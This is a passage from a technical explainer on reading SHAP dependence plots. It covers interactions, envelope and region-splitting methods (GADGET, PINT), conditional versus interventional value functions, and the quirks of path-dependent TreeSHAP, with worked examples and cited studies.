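$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}(3a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(ab) = \frac{a(b+3)}{2}, \qquad \phi_b = \tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 3a) = \frac{a(b-3)}{2}$$

For cases with $b = -1$, the formulas give these values:

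| $a$ | Prediction | SHAP value of $a$ | SHAP value of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | −4 |

The dots for $a$ rise by 1 for each unit of $a$, while the prediction falls by 1. The SHAP value of $b$ accounts for the difference of −2. It falls by 2 for each unit of $a$ although $b$ stays at −1, and the plot for $a$ does not show this.

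The slope of the dots, $(b+3)/2$, is halfway between the case's own slope, $b$, and the average slope over all cases, 3, because the SHAP value mixes the effect for this case with the effect for a typical case. When $b$ is between −3 and 0, the dots rise with $a$ even though the prediction falls. If $b$ has a standard deviation of 2, the prediction falls as $a$ rises in about 7% of cases, and the dots rise in nearly all of those cases.

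SHAP interaction values solve the problem in this example. The main effect of $a$ is $3a$, and its interaction value with $b$ is $a(b-3)/2$. The main effect plus twice the interaction value is $3a + a(b-3) = ab$, the actual effect of $a$ in that case.

When more features interact, each feature's plot shows a smaller share of their joint effect. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, considered a product of $d$ independent features with mean zero. If any feature is unknown, the expected output is zero, because the unknown feature averages to zero. When features are revealed one at a time, only the last one changes the expected output. Each feature comes last equally often, so every feature's SHAP value is $f(x)/d$. With ten features, the dots for one feature show a tenth of its true slope.

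The two features get equal shares whatever their size. If $a = 0.1$ and $b = 10$, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, yet raising $a$ by 1 would increase the output by 10, while raising $b$ by 1 would increase it by only 0.1. Kumar and colleagues conclude that for models that are not additive, SHAP values are a poor guide to which change in the data would change the prediction most. The equal split is still reasonable if the question is what happens when a feature is removed, because removing either factor would remove the whole product.

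A general formula covers both the pairs and the longer products. For three independent features, write the model as a sum of main effects $g_a$, $g_b$ and $g_c$, interactions between pairs, such as $g_{ab}$, and a three-way interaction $g_{abc}$. Herbinger and colleagues use a result by Herren and Hahn (2022), which gives

$$\phi_a = g_a + \tfrac{1}{2}(g_{ab} + g_{ac}) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,g_{abc}$$

Changing $a$ in a real case changes its main effect and all its interactions in full, but the dependence plot contains all of the main effect, half of each two-way interaction and a third of the three-way interaction. Variance scales with the square of these fractions, so a three-way interaction contributes only a ninth of its variance to the spread, and analysts can easily miss it.

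### Three ways to misread the plot

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, examined what this means for someone who has to use such a plot. They imagine a doctor who uses a model to predict chronic heart disease and wants to know whether to trust its prediction for a 43-year-old patient. The SHAP value for the patient's age is −0.22. They trained their models on a public heart-disease dataset that combines patients from several hospitals, and describe three conclusions that the doctor might draw:

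- *Stability*: similar patients of a similar age have similar SHAP values for age.
- *Extrapolation*: a 53-year-old patient has a SHAP value of zero, so this patient's predicted risk would be higher if he or she were ten years older.
- *Monotonicity*: the SHAP values in the plot increase with age, so the predicted risk increases with age.

A doctor cannot tell from a single SHAP value whether similar patients get similar values, but can check this by plotting many patients. In a random forest of 100 trees with no depth limit, the 50 patients most similar to one patient had both positive and negative SHAP values for age, even when they were almost the same age. In a boosted model with 100 trees of depth 3, the values were more stable, and most patients aged around 43 had values between about −0.3 and −0.1.

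A plot also corrects some mistakes about the direction of a feature's effect. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a standard normal distribution. A person with $x = 1$ has a SHAP value of +2 and may think that a higher $x$ would improve the score, but a dependence plot would show that the score peaks at $x = 1$.

Conclusions about extrapolation and monotonicity have no such remedy. They require the model to be at least approximately additive. In the same boosted model, Günther and colleagues found a patient for whom both conclusions were wrong. Across this patient and the 50 most similar ones, the SHAP values for age were stable and rose with age. But when the researchers changed only this patient's age and reran the model, the predicted risk fell.

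By local accuracy, the other features' combined SHAP values must have fallen by more than age's rose. Günther and colleagues suggest exercise-induced angina (chest pain during exertion) as one such feature. Its SHAP values ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 among similar patients who had it, so they depended on something else, possibly age. The researchers did not test whether age was responsible.

Günther and colleagues selected these patients to show what can go wrong, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often it does. The doctor is also hypothetical, and the paper leaves how people actually interpret SHAP values to future user studies.

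### When a small spread is reassuring

Günther and colleagues prove that small vertical spreads can justify reading the plots as effects, but only if the spread is small for every feature. Their measure of spread is the variance of the SHAP values among cases with the same feature value, averaged over a region of similar cases. Suppose that this is at most $\varepsilon$ for each of the $d$ features:

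$$E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\phi_j \mid X_j)\bigr] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } j$$

Draw a curve through the middle of the dots in each plot, and let $g$ be the additive model that adds up these curves and the average prediction. Then

$$E\bigl[(f(X) - g(X))^2\bigr] \le d^2 \varepsilon$$

The bound holds because the prediction is the average prediction plus all the SHAP values. The gap between $f$ and $g$ is therefore the sum of the $d$ vertical distances between a case's dots and the curves. Each distance is typically at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so their sum is typically at most $d\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and squaring this gives the bound.

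Small spreads in individual plots can add up to a large error when a model has many features. With ten features and a typical spread of 0.1 in each plot, the additive model could be off by as much as 1, which in log-odds would multiply the odds by 2.7. The error reaches this size only if the distances in all ten plots are in the same direction. If they are unrelated, it is about 0.3.

The product example, $f = ab$ with a mean of 3 for $b$, shows why the condition has to cover every feature. Among cases where $b$ is between −1.1 and −0.9 and $a$ is between −1 and 1, the dots for $a$ lie within 0.05 of a rising straight line, but the prediction falls as $a$ increases. The plot for $a$ alone gives no sign of this problem, but in the plot for $b$ the SHAP values range from about −2 to 2 even though $b$ barely changes.

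The example also shows that the theorem does not hold in reverse within a region. The prediction in this region is almost exactly $-a$, which is additive, but the SHAP values of $b$ still spread widely. SHAP compares each case with the whole dataset, so its values include interactions outside the region. Günther and colleagues prove a reverse result only for a model that is within $\varepsilon$ of an additive one at every combination of feature values, including combinations that do not occur in the data. The spread for each feature, measured as a variance, is then at most $4\varepsilon^2$.

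### An envelope around the dots

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever supplies a model's explanations should attach an explanation card, which tells the user which conclusions are valid for this model and patient. For SHAP, the card has a dependence plot for each feature with two dotted lines around the dots, which they construct as follows:

1. Find the 50 cases most similar to the patient. The ranges of their feature values define a box.
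2. Plot the SHAP values of these cases and fit a curve to them as an estimate of the feature's effect.
3. For each case, vary the feature across the box while keeping the other features fixed, and record the prediction. This is the case's ICE curve.
4. Shift each curve up or down so that it passes through the case's own dot.
5. At each value of the feature, draw one dotted line at the highest of the shifted curves and one at the lowest.

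The space between the dotted lines is the envelope. In an additive model, all the shifted curves coincide and the envelope has no width. In the example with $b = -1$, a case with $a = a_i$ has the shifted curve $-a + 2a_i$. For values of $a_i$ from −1 to 1, the envelope is 4 units wide at every point, while the prediction changes by only 2 across the range. Without the envelope, the rising line of dots would have looked reliable.

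The check worked as intended in the heart-disease data. For one patient with a predicted score of 0.565 (a positive score means disease), the envelope was narrow and the dots roughly followed the effect of age. For the patient whose predicted risk fell with age, the envelope was very wide. Both envelopes came from the same boosted model, so a doctor would need to check each patient separately.

The envelope has limits:

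- It covers the cases used to draw it. A new patient inside the box could have a curve that lies outside the dotted lines.
- Because it uses the highest and lowest curves, a single unusual case can make it wide. Günther and colleagues do not set a width at which the plot stops being usable.
- The box can be large. For the patient with the narrow envelope, it included men aged 29 to 62 with resting blood pressures from 112 to 160 mmHg.
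- Varying age while keeping everything else fixed can create combinations that no real patient has.

A wide envelope also shows only that the plot is misleading. To find out how the model's prediction would change if this patient were older, the doctor needs the patient's ICE curve, which doesn't require SHAP values.

### Splitting the data into regions

Instead of checking one case at a time, Herbinger and colleagues divide the data into regions where the interactions are weaker. Their method is called GADGET, short for generalized additive decomposition of global effects, and it works with partial dependence, accumulated local effects and SHAP dependence plots. For SHAP, it goes through these steps:

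1. The analyst chooses the features to explain and the features that may be used for splitting the data.
2. The program fits a smooth curve to the dots for each feature to be explained and adds up the squared vertical distances from the dots to the curve.
3. It tries every possible split, such as age above or below 32, and calculates the same total for the two halves.
4. It keeps the split with the smallest total and repeats the procedure inside each half until further splits bring little improvement.

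Herbinger and colleagues prove that enough splits will remove all the spread caused by interactions, provided the splitting features include every feature that interacts with the features of interest.

One example of the GADGET method uses three independent features. The outcome is $3x_1 + x_3$ if $x_3$ is positive and $-3x_1 + x_3$ if it isn't, plus noise. For a neural network trained on 500 cases, the partial dependence curve of $x_1$ was almost flat because the two slopes cancelled out. GADGET split the data at $x_3 \approx 0$, which removed about 98% of the differences between the ICE curves of $x_1$ and revealed the two slopes.

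The SHAP version found the same split, but the slopes were half as steep, about 1.5 and −1.5, because SHAP assigned half of the interaction to $x_3$. Recalculating the SHAP values with only the cases in each region gives $x_1$ its full slope, since there is no interaction left to divide within a region.

Recalculation matters even more for interactions among several features. Herbinger and colleagues tested this with five features, where the slope of $x_1$ depended on $x_3$, then on $x_4$ or $x_5$, and in one branch on $x_2$ as well. The correct answer was five regions. They repeated the experiment 30 times with a boosted tree model:

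| Method | Repetitions with a second level of splits | Median number of regions |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 90% | 5 |
| Accumulated local effects | 93% | 7 |
| SHAP, recalculated after each split | 87% | 5 |
| SHAP, not recalculated | 10% | 2 |

Without recalculation, GADGET usually stopped after the first split, as the shrinking shares of one half, one third and one quarter would suggest. An analyst reading an ordinary SHAP dependence plot faces the same difficulty, because its SHAP values are also computed from the whole dataset.

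In another simulation, the researchers varied the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_3$. Up to a correlation of 0.7, all versions of GADGET chose the correct feature for the first split. When the correlation was 0.9 and the model was a neural network, the partial dependence version chose the wrong feature in 30% of the repetitions and the SHAP version did so in one of 30. The SHAP version also made an unnecessary second split in seven repetitions.

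Some vertical spread comes from noise that the model has learned. To distinguish it from real interactions, Herbinger and colleagues developed PINT (permutation-based interaction detection), which shuffles the outcomes among the cases to destroy any real relationship, then refits the model and measures the spread for each feature. After many repetitions, PINT flags a feature as interacting if its spread in the original model is greater than in 95% of the shuffled ones. In 1,000 simulated datasets with no real effects, it flagged each feature about 5% of the time. As the researchers made a real interaction stronger, PINT came to flag the two features involved almost every time, while it almost never flagged the other two. PINT can give too many false alarms when features depend strongly on each other.

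GADGET has also found interactions in real data. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Herbinger and colleagues trained a model on the risk categories it gave to 3,373 defendants and applied the partial dependence version of GADGET. They report similar results with SHAP. GADGET split the data first by age and then by the number of earlier crimes, which removed 86% of the spread. For defendants with few earlier crimes, the predicted risk dropped quickly with age and was low by 32. For those with more than four, it dropped slowly. Differences by ethnicity and gender were larger among older defendants with many earlier crimes and younger ones with few, which the overall plots did not show.

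The method works best when a few sharp boundaries separate the groups. A smooth interaction such as $f = ab$ has no such boundary. If $b$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a split at $b = 0$ removes 75% of the variance that the interaction causes in the plot for $a$, and four equal regions remove 94%, but no number of splits removes all of it. Each split also adds another set of plots to read.

*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) takes a more local approach. It starts with one case and plots the average prediction for each value of a feature. It then narrows the data to cases that resemble the chosen one in a second feature, then a third, and so on. For bike rentals, the curve over the hours of the day has rush-hour peaks. These disappear when the data include only weekends, and the curve changes again when the data include only winter weekends. FINCH uses only real cases, so it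 never runs the model on impossible combinations of feature values. But it doesn't hold the other features fixed, so a curve can reflect anything that differs between the cases being averaged.

### Does scatter mean that the model has learned badly?

Some researchers interpret the vertical spread as a sign of uncertainty. Clark, Avila and colleagues (2026), in *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds*, studied the background light in images from an ultraviolet camera on the Hubble Space Telescope. Much of this light comes from the glow of the Earth's upper atmosphere, and for most filters the background varies more than tenfold between exposures. They trained random forests on 8,640 exposures to predict the background from 23 features, such as the height of the Sun, the temperature of the camera and the number of sunspots. They then drew a SHAP dependence plot for each feature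 and filter.

Clark and colleagues advise readers to distrust any trend in a plot with a lot of scatter. They expect a reliably learned relationship to produce a tight trend, so they say the scatter shows that the model "does not have a stable grasp" of the relationship.

With exact interventional SHAP values, vertical scatter in a dependence plot shows that the fitted model contains an interaction involving that feature. The interaction may be real, or it may be noise that the model has fitted. Scatter doesn't measure how well the model has learned. A model that has learned $f = ab$ perfectly still produces a bow tie, and a feature with no interactions in the model has no scatter, however badly the model has learned its effect. With conditional SHAP values, correlation between features can also produce scatter.

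Clark and colleagues estimated their SHAP values by sampling the possible orders, with 250 exposures supplying the values of the unknown features. They found that using more than 250 exposures did not make the results more reliable. Estimates like these contain some error, but it cannot explain scatter in a feature without interactions, because every order gives the same step for such a feature.

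The paper's account of the physics gives reasons to expect real interactions. When the Sun is less active, the glowing layers of the atmosphere become thinner and lower, which can increase the background when the telescope points close to the edge of the Earth. The effect of sunspots should then depend on where the telescope is pointing. If a model had learned this correctly, exposures with the same number of sunspots would have different SHAP values for that feature.

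A tight trend doesn't show that a model has learned well. An additive model fitted to pure noise gives perfectly tight plots for every feature. A tight plot was also misleading for the heart-disease patient whose dots rose with age while the predicted risk fell.

These assumptions also affected how Clark and colleagues ordered the features in their summary plots. They ranked features by Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently the SHAP value rises or falls with the feature, and described those near the bottom as more likely to have poorly learned or spurious effects. But in the product model, $a$ would have a Kendall's tau of zero, even though the output depends entirely on $a$ and $b$. A feature with a perfectly symmetrical U-shaped effect would also have a tau of zero. One of their plots shows a U shape, with the predicted background higher at both low and high strengths of the Earth's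 magnetic field.

Their advice is still a good reason for caution. Random forests with deep trees can fit noise as complicated local interactions, especially where there are few cases. The unstable heart-disease plot came from such a model. Clark and colleagues found similar spikes and jumps in some of their plots, and scatter often increased at the ends of a feature's range.

Colouring the dots by a second feature is a quick first check. If the colours change smoothly from the bottom of the spread to the top, as age did in the blood pressure plot, a single interaction accounts for much of the spread. PINT is a stricter test. For the Hubble data, it would mean shuffling the measured backgrounds among the exposures and refitting the forests. If a feature's spread were no larger than in the shuffled versions, noise alone could have produced it.

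## What the plot shows when features are correlated

The invented models in the last section had independent features, so interventional and conditional SHAP gave the same plots. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods are certain to agree only when features are independent. In real data, waist size is correlated with body mass index and blood pressure with age, so the two methods can give very different SHAP dependence plots for the same fitted model.

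### A sloping line for an unused feature

Take the model $f(a, b) = a$, which ignores $b$. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ both have a standard normal distribution and that their correlation is 0.9. Among cases with a given value of $b$, the average of $a$ is then $0.9b$. Conditional SHAP uses this fact and interventional SHAP does not, so their expected outputs differ when only $b$ is known:

| Known features | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
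|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ | $a$ | $a$ |
| $b$ | 0 | $0.9b$ |
| both | $a$ | $a$ |

Averaging over the two orders gives interventional SHAP values of $a$ for the feature $a$ and 0 for $b$. The conditional SHAP values are

$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 0.9b) = a - 0.45b, \qquad \phi_b = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9b) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - a) = 0.45b$$

On the interventional plots, the dots for $a$ form a line with slope 1, and the dots for $b$ lie flat at zero. On the conditional plots, the dots for $b$ form a line with slope 0.45, although changing $b$ never changes the output. The dots for $a$ spread out vertically, because cases with the same $a$ have different values of $b$. For example, three cases with $a = 1$ and $b$ equal to 0.5, 1 and 1.5 have SHAP values of about 0.78, 0.55 and 0.33 for $a$. The model contains no interaction, so an analyst can treat vertical spread as a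 sign of interaction only with interventional SHAP.

The ranking changes too. The mean absolute conditional SHAP value is 0.50 for $a$ and 0.36 for $b$, so $b$ ranks close behind $a$ even though the function uses only $a$.

This is consistent with Shapley's formula, which gives no credit to a feature that adds nothing to any set of other features. When nothing else is known, $b$ does add something, because it moves the expected output from 0 to $0.9b$. Raskutti and colleagues make the general point that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the value function. Interventional SHAP always gives zero to a feature that the function ignores. Conditional SHAP generally does so only if the feature also carries no information about the features the function uses.

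### Steep lines from a nearly constant model

Now suppose $f(a, b) = 5a - 5b$ and the correlation rises to 0.99. A linear regression on two almost identical features can easily produce coefficients like these, because large opposite weights nearly cancel. The variance of the predictions is only $25 \times (2 - 2 \times 0.99) = 0.5$, so their standard deviation is about 0.7.

The model is additive, so the interventional SHAP values are $5a$ and $-5b$. The plots show one steep rising line and one steep falling line, and each feature has a mean absolute SHAP value of about 4. Conditional SHAP gives

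$$\phi_a = 2.525a - 2.475b, \qquad \phi_b = 2.475a - 2.525b$$

with a mean absolute value of about 0.28 for each. For a case with $a = 2$ and $b = 1.9$, the two methods divide the same prediction very differently:

| Method | SHAP value of $a$ | SHAP value of $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 10 | −9.5 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.5 |

Either plot can lead an analyst to a bad choice of features. If we add an independent standard normal feature $c$, the model becomes $5a - 5b + c$. The new feature accounts for two thirds of the variance in the predictions (1 out of 1.5), but interventional SHAP ranks it last, with a mean absolute value of 0.8 against about 4 for each of the others. Conditional SHAP ranks it first.

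The conditional plot also hides how strongly the output responds to $a$ alone. Its dots for $a$ form an almost flat band with a slope of about 0.07, but if $a$ rises by 0.1 and $b$ stays fixed, the output rises by 0.5, most of a standard deviation. That is a slope of 5, and it is the one needed to predict how the model would react to a fault in one of two sensors.

### Setting an input or learning its value

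The dispute over the two methods began with the original SHAP paper. Lundberg and Lee defined $v(S)$ as a conditional expectation but computed it as if the features were independent, which gives interventional SHAP. Some researchers tried to correct the computation, while others concluded that the definition was wrong.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, wanted to fix the computation. They start from the idea that $v(S)$ should be as close as possible to the model's output for a case when only the features in $S$ are known. The average output among cases that share the known values has the smallest expected squared error, so $v(S)$ should be the conditional expectation. They add that features in observational data are very rarely independent, and conclude that assuming independence can produce very wrong explanations even for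 a linear model. The SHAP values of 10 and −9.5 for a prediction of 0.5 illustrate the kind of explanation they mean.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that the conditional expectation was wrong from the start, and that such repairs made SHAP worse. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A model is a technical system whose inputs cause its output. A patient's real blood pressure is one thing, and the number that a nurse types into the model is another.
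2. To find out how much an input contributes, one should ask what the output would be if someone set that input to its value by hand.
3. Typing a number into one field leaves the other fields alone. The unknown inputs therefore keep their usual distribution, including the correlations among themselves.
4. The right value function is therefore $v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, which is interventional SHAP.

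The argument concerns only how the model's inputs cause its output, so it doesn't require knowing how the real features cause one another. To show the problem with conditional SHAP, Janzing and colleagues use a model that outputs the first of two identical yes-or-no features. When both features are 1, conditional SHAP gives each feature 1/4, while interventional SHAP gives the first 1/2 and the second 0.

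They also ran experiments with linear models, but these are weaker evidence than the argument. In 1,000 runs, they measured how far each version's SHAP values were from $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Interventional SHAP came closer, but this expression is the formula for interventional SHAP in a linear model, so the experiments could not have favoured conditional SHAP.

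The disagreement is about what it means for a feature to be missing. For Aas and colleagues, a missing feature is one whose value must be guessed from the known features, using its correlations with them. For Janzing and colleagues, it is an input that nobody has set yet. Both definitions are coherent, and the Shapley formula cannot settle the dispute because it takes $v(S)$ as given.

### Combinations that never occur

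Another objection to interventional SHAP is that it runs the model on impossible cases. It fills in missing features by combining one patient's known values with another patient's values for the rest, which can produce a patient with a very large waist and a very low body mass index. The combinations that can occur make up the data support. Interventional SHAP runs the model across the larger extended support, in which each feature varies over its own range independently of the others.

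Suppose that the model in the first example instead outputs $a$, plus 10 whenever $a$ and $b$ differ by more than 2. With a correlation of 0.9, fewer than one case in 100,000 meets this condition, so on an ordinary dataset the predictions are the same as those of $f = a$.

Take a case with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, for which the output is 2. When only $a$ is known, interventional SHAP combines $a = 2$ with every value of $b$ in the data. In half of these combinations $b$ is below 0, so the extra 10 applies, and the expected output is 7. When only $b$ is known, it is about 1.6. The SHAP values are

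$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}(7) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 1.6) = 3.7, \qquad \phi_b = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.6) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 7) = -1.7$$

Without the extra rule they would be 2 and 0. The rule keeps the plot for $b$ from being flat, even though the rule has almost certainly never affected a real prediction.

An interventional SHAP plot correctly shows the rule, which is part of the fitted function, but training gives no reason to trust what a model does in regions where it had no data. Dishonest developers can also exploit the plot's reliance on these regions. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) cites research on such attacks. A developer can build a model that is biased on real cases but unbiased on impossible ones, so that the SHAP values hide the bias.

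People who read explanations may not notice the problem. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a 2026 audit, included a version of SHAP that samples each missing feature separately. This breaks even the correlations among the missing features, so it produces more impossible cases than ordinary interventional SHAP. The participating analysts still rated this version the clearest.

Conditional SHAP stays within the data support, but it is much harder to compute because it needs the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, for every set of known features. Aas and colleagues, who wrote the R package shapr, offer several ways to estimate this distribution, including one that assumes it is normal and one that gives more weight to real cases close to the one being explained. A poor estimate can bring back the impossible combinations or blur real differences. *Semiparametric Inference for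 Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) points out that neither shapr nor a newer package, xplainfi, gives confidence intervals with proven coverage for its conditional importances, and proposes a method for conditional SAGE values.

Random sampling adds some noise to both conditional and interventional SHAP. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared them on a diabetes dataset, keeping two neural networks fixed while changing the random seed. Two runs agreed on a patient's three most important features in 83.9% of comparisons with conditional SHAP and 77.0% with interventional SHAP. These figures are not fully comparable, because the conditional runs used 1,000 samples and the interventional runs used 100 background cases.

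### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the question. Interventional SHAP suits questions about a particular model, and conditional SHAP suits questions about the data the model learned from.

One example uses data from 25,535 people in the US health survey NHANES. A linear model predicts death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but doesn't use body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit. Conditional SHAP gave it some because it is correlated with the four features the model uses, and their credit became relatively smaller.

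Chen and colleagues see a use for this. A lender might remove a protected characteristic such as race from a model that can still reconstruct it from other features, and conditional SHAP would give race some credit. They concede that an analyst could also find the features that stand in for race with a simple check of correlations. But an analyst who used conditional SHAP values to list the features a model relies on would include one that the model never received.

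In the credit example, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, replaced up to ten of them, one by one, with the average, and recorded the change in the predicted log-odds of default. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster than the observational one.

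As Chen and colleagues point out, this result follows from how logistic regression works. Setting a feature to its mean changes the log-odds by exactly the feature's interventional SHAP value, so no other ranking could do better at picking the largest changes. The example shows which version fits the applicant's question about the model, but it does not address whether an applicant could change one feature without changing others.

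One experiment compared conditional and interventional SHAP on questions about the data. It used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia and an invented drug response equal to the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. The model was a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. If the lasso keeps the wrong gene of a correlated pair, conditional SHAP still gives the right one some credit, while interventional SHAP gives it none.

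Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit without conditional SHAP by fitting an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Because the weights were already spread, interventional SHAP values for that model spread the credit over those genes too.

### Splitting the credit in two

Michiels and colleagues disagree that conditional SHAP is true only to the data. They argue that it reflects both the model and the data, and that an analyst can separate the two.

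When feature $i$ joins a set $S$ of known features, the expected output changes for two reasons. First, setting $i$ to its value changes the output directly, with the unknown features still distributed as they were before. Second, knowing $i$ shifts the distribution of the unknown features, which changes the expected output again. Michiels and colleagues average each part over all orders in which the features can be added, and a feature's conditional SHAP value is the sum of the two averages.

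For $f = a$, all of $b$'s credit, $0.45b$, comes from dependence and its direct part is zero, so an analyst who sees the split would not mistake $b$ for an input that the model uses. For $f = 5a - 5b$ at $a = 2$ and $b = 1.9$, the dot for $a$ is near zero, at 0.35, because a direct part of 5.30 and a dependence part of −4.95 almost cancel.

The direct part differs from interventional SHAP because it still fills in unknown features based on the known ones. The direct parts alone also do not add up to the prediction. For $f = a$, they add up to $a - 0.45b$.

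Michiels and colleagues motivate the split with one function, $f = x_1$, in two settings. In a court, $x_1$ records whether a convict has reoffended before and $x_2$ is race. The explanation should show the convict that the model does not use race directly. In a hospital, $x_1$ is a high heart rate, $x_2$ is obesity and the output is the risk of a heart attack. They argue that the explanation should give obesity some credit, because losing weight could lower the heart rate and so the predicted risk.

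Conditional SHAP is not enough for the hospital example, because the correlation would be the same whether obesity raised the heart rate or some third condition caused both. Weight loss would lower the predicted risk only in the first case. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that conditional SHAP relies on association, but they use it because analysts often have no causal knowledge about the features.

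With such knowledge, an analyst could divide the credit in other ways. Bucur (2025), in a set of slides on causal Shapley values, compares three divisions for a linear model that uses only one of two related features. Applied to $f = a$ with a correlation of 0.9, they are:

| Division | Credit of $a$ | Credit of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect only | $a$ | 0 |
| Evenly split | $a - 0.45b$ | $0.45b$ |
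| Root cause | $a - 0.9b$ | $0.9b$ |

The direct division matches interventional SHAP, and the even split matches conditional SHAP. The root-cause division makes sense if $b$ causes $a$, since it gives $b$ credit for everything $b$ passes on.

These choices can reverse a ranking. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) compared interventional, conditional and asymmetric SHAP values in a simulation where a gene feature, G, and another feature, D, were dependent. Asymmetric values introduce the features in a fixed causal order. The model explained 88% of the variance in the outcome. Of this, G accounted for 11 percentage points and D for 66 with interventional values, 25 and 50 with conditional values, and 48 and 26 with asymmetric values. The SHAP scatter plots also changed, and the curve for G was most pronounced with asymmetric values.

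In some tables, one column fully determines another, as a postcode determines a region. *RelShap* (2026) works through a linear model of such data. When the method respects the rule linking the columns, half of the credit that interventional SHAP gives to the determined feature moves to the feature that determines it.

### Which version the software uses

Many analysts use whatever value function their software gives them. In the SHAP library, KernelSHAP draws the unknown features from background data without regard to the known ones, so it is interventional. For tree models, TreeExplainer defaults to "auto", according to the current SHAP documentation. This setting computes interventional SHAP values if the analyst supplies a background dataset and uses path-dependent TreeSHAP otherwise.

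This default dates from version 0.47, released in March 2025. The newest version in SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) is 0.52.0, from May 2026. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* describes recent releases as interventional by default, which is true only when there is background data. Another library, shapiq, uses the path-dependent method by default. Two analysts who kept the default settings could therefore draw different plots from the same model and data.

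Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background data because the trees store how many training cases went down each branch, and the method uses these counts to weight the branches at a split on an unknown feature. Lundberg and colleagues presented it as a way to approximate conditional SHAP, but it does so only partly.

For example, suppose $a$ and $b$ are binary features. Both are 1 in 40% of cases, both are 0 in another 40%, and each of the two mixed combinations makes up 10%. The model outputs 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. One tree for this function splits on $a$ first, then on $b$ if $a = 1$.

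Suppose both features are 1. If only $a$ is known, the method follows the branch for $a = 1$, where 80% of the training cases have $b = 1$. The expected output is 0.8, which is the conditional answer. If only $b$ is known, the method weights the two branches at the top of the tree equally, because half of all cases have $a = 1$. The expected output is 0.5, which is the interventional answer. The counts at each split reflect the splits above it but not those below it.

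With nothing known, the expected output is 0.4, so the SHAP values are $\frac{1}{2}(0.8 - 0.4) + \frac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) = 0.45$ for $a$ and 0.15 for $b$. A tree that splits on $b$ first computes the same function, but the values swap:

| Method | SHAP value of $a$ | SHAP value of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree splits on $a$ first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on $b$ first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
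| Interventional, either tree | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, prove that the path-dependent method estimates neither interventional nor conditional SHAP values, however large the dataset. They also built two trees that compute the same function and have almost identical training statistics, but for which the method ranks different features as most important in a sizeable part of the data. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) reports another such pair, in which a feature's SHAP value was positive for one tree and negative for the other. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the error to an assumption that the features used in splits are independent of the remaining ones. In simulations, Aas and colleagues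 found that the method could be highly inaccurate when features were dependent.

In a path-dependent plot, a feature gets no credit from a tree that never splits on it, so a sloping line shows that the trees use the feature. The line's height, however, may depend partly on where the splits are.

Some papers define one version of SHAP values and compute another. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) defines SHAP values with conditional expectations, but its experiments used DeepExplainer, the SHAP library's program for neural networks, which takes missing values from background cases and does not estimate conditional distributions. The data, on 15,931 people, contained several groups of highly correlated features. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. For a dependence plot, it would help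 to name the value function, the background data and the software version.

### Staying close to real cases

Accumulated local effects plots avoid most impossible combinations without estimating conditional distributions, because they change a feature's value only slightly in each case. In the model with the extra rule for cases where $a$ and $b$ differ by more than 2, no real case comes close to meeting that condition, so the curve for $b$ is flat and the curve for $a$ is a line with slope 1.

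For $f = 5a - 5b$, the accumulated local effects curves have slopes of 5 and −5, as in the interventional SHAP plots. These slopes are correct for small changes in one feature. But the curve for $a$ rises by 20 between $a = -2$ and $a = 2$, and no two real cases differ that much in their predictions, because $b$ rises along with $a$. When features are strongly correlated, an accumulated local effects plot is reliable over short distances but not for comparing the two ends of the range.

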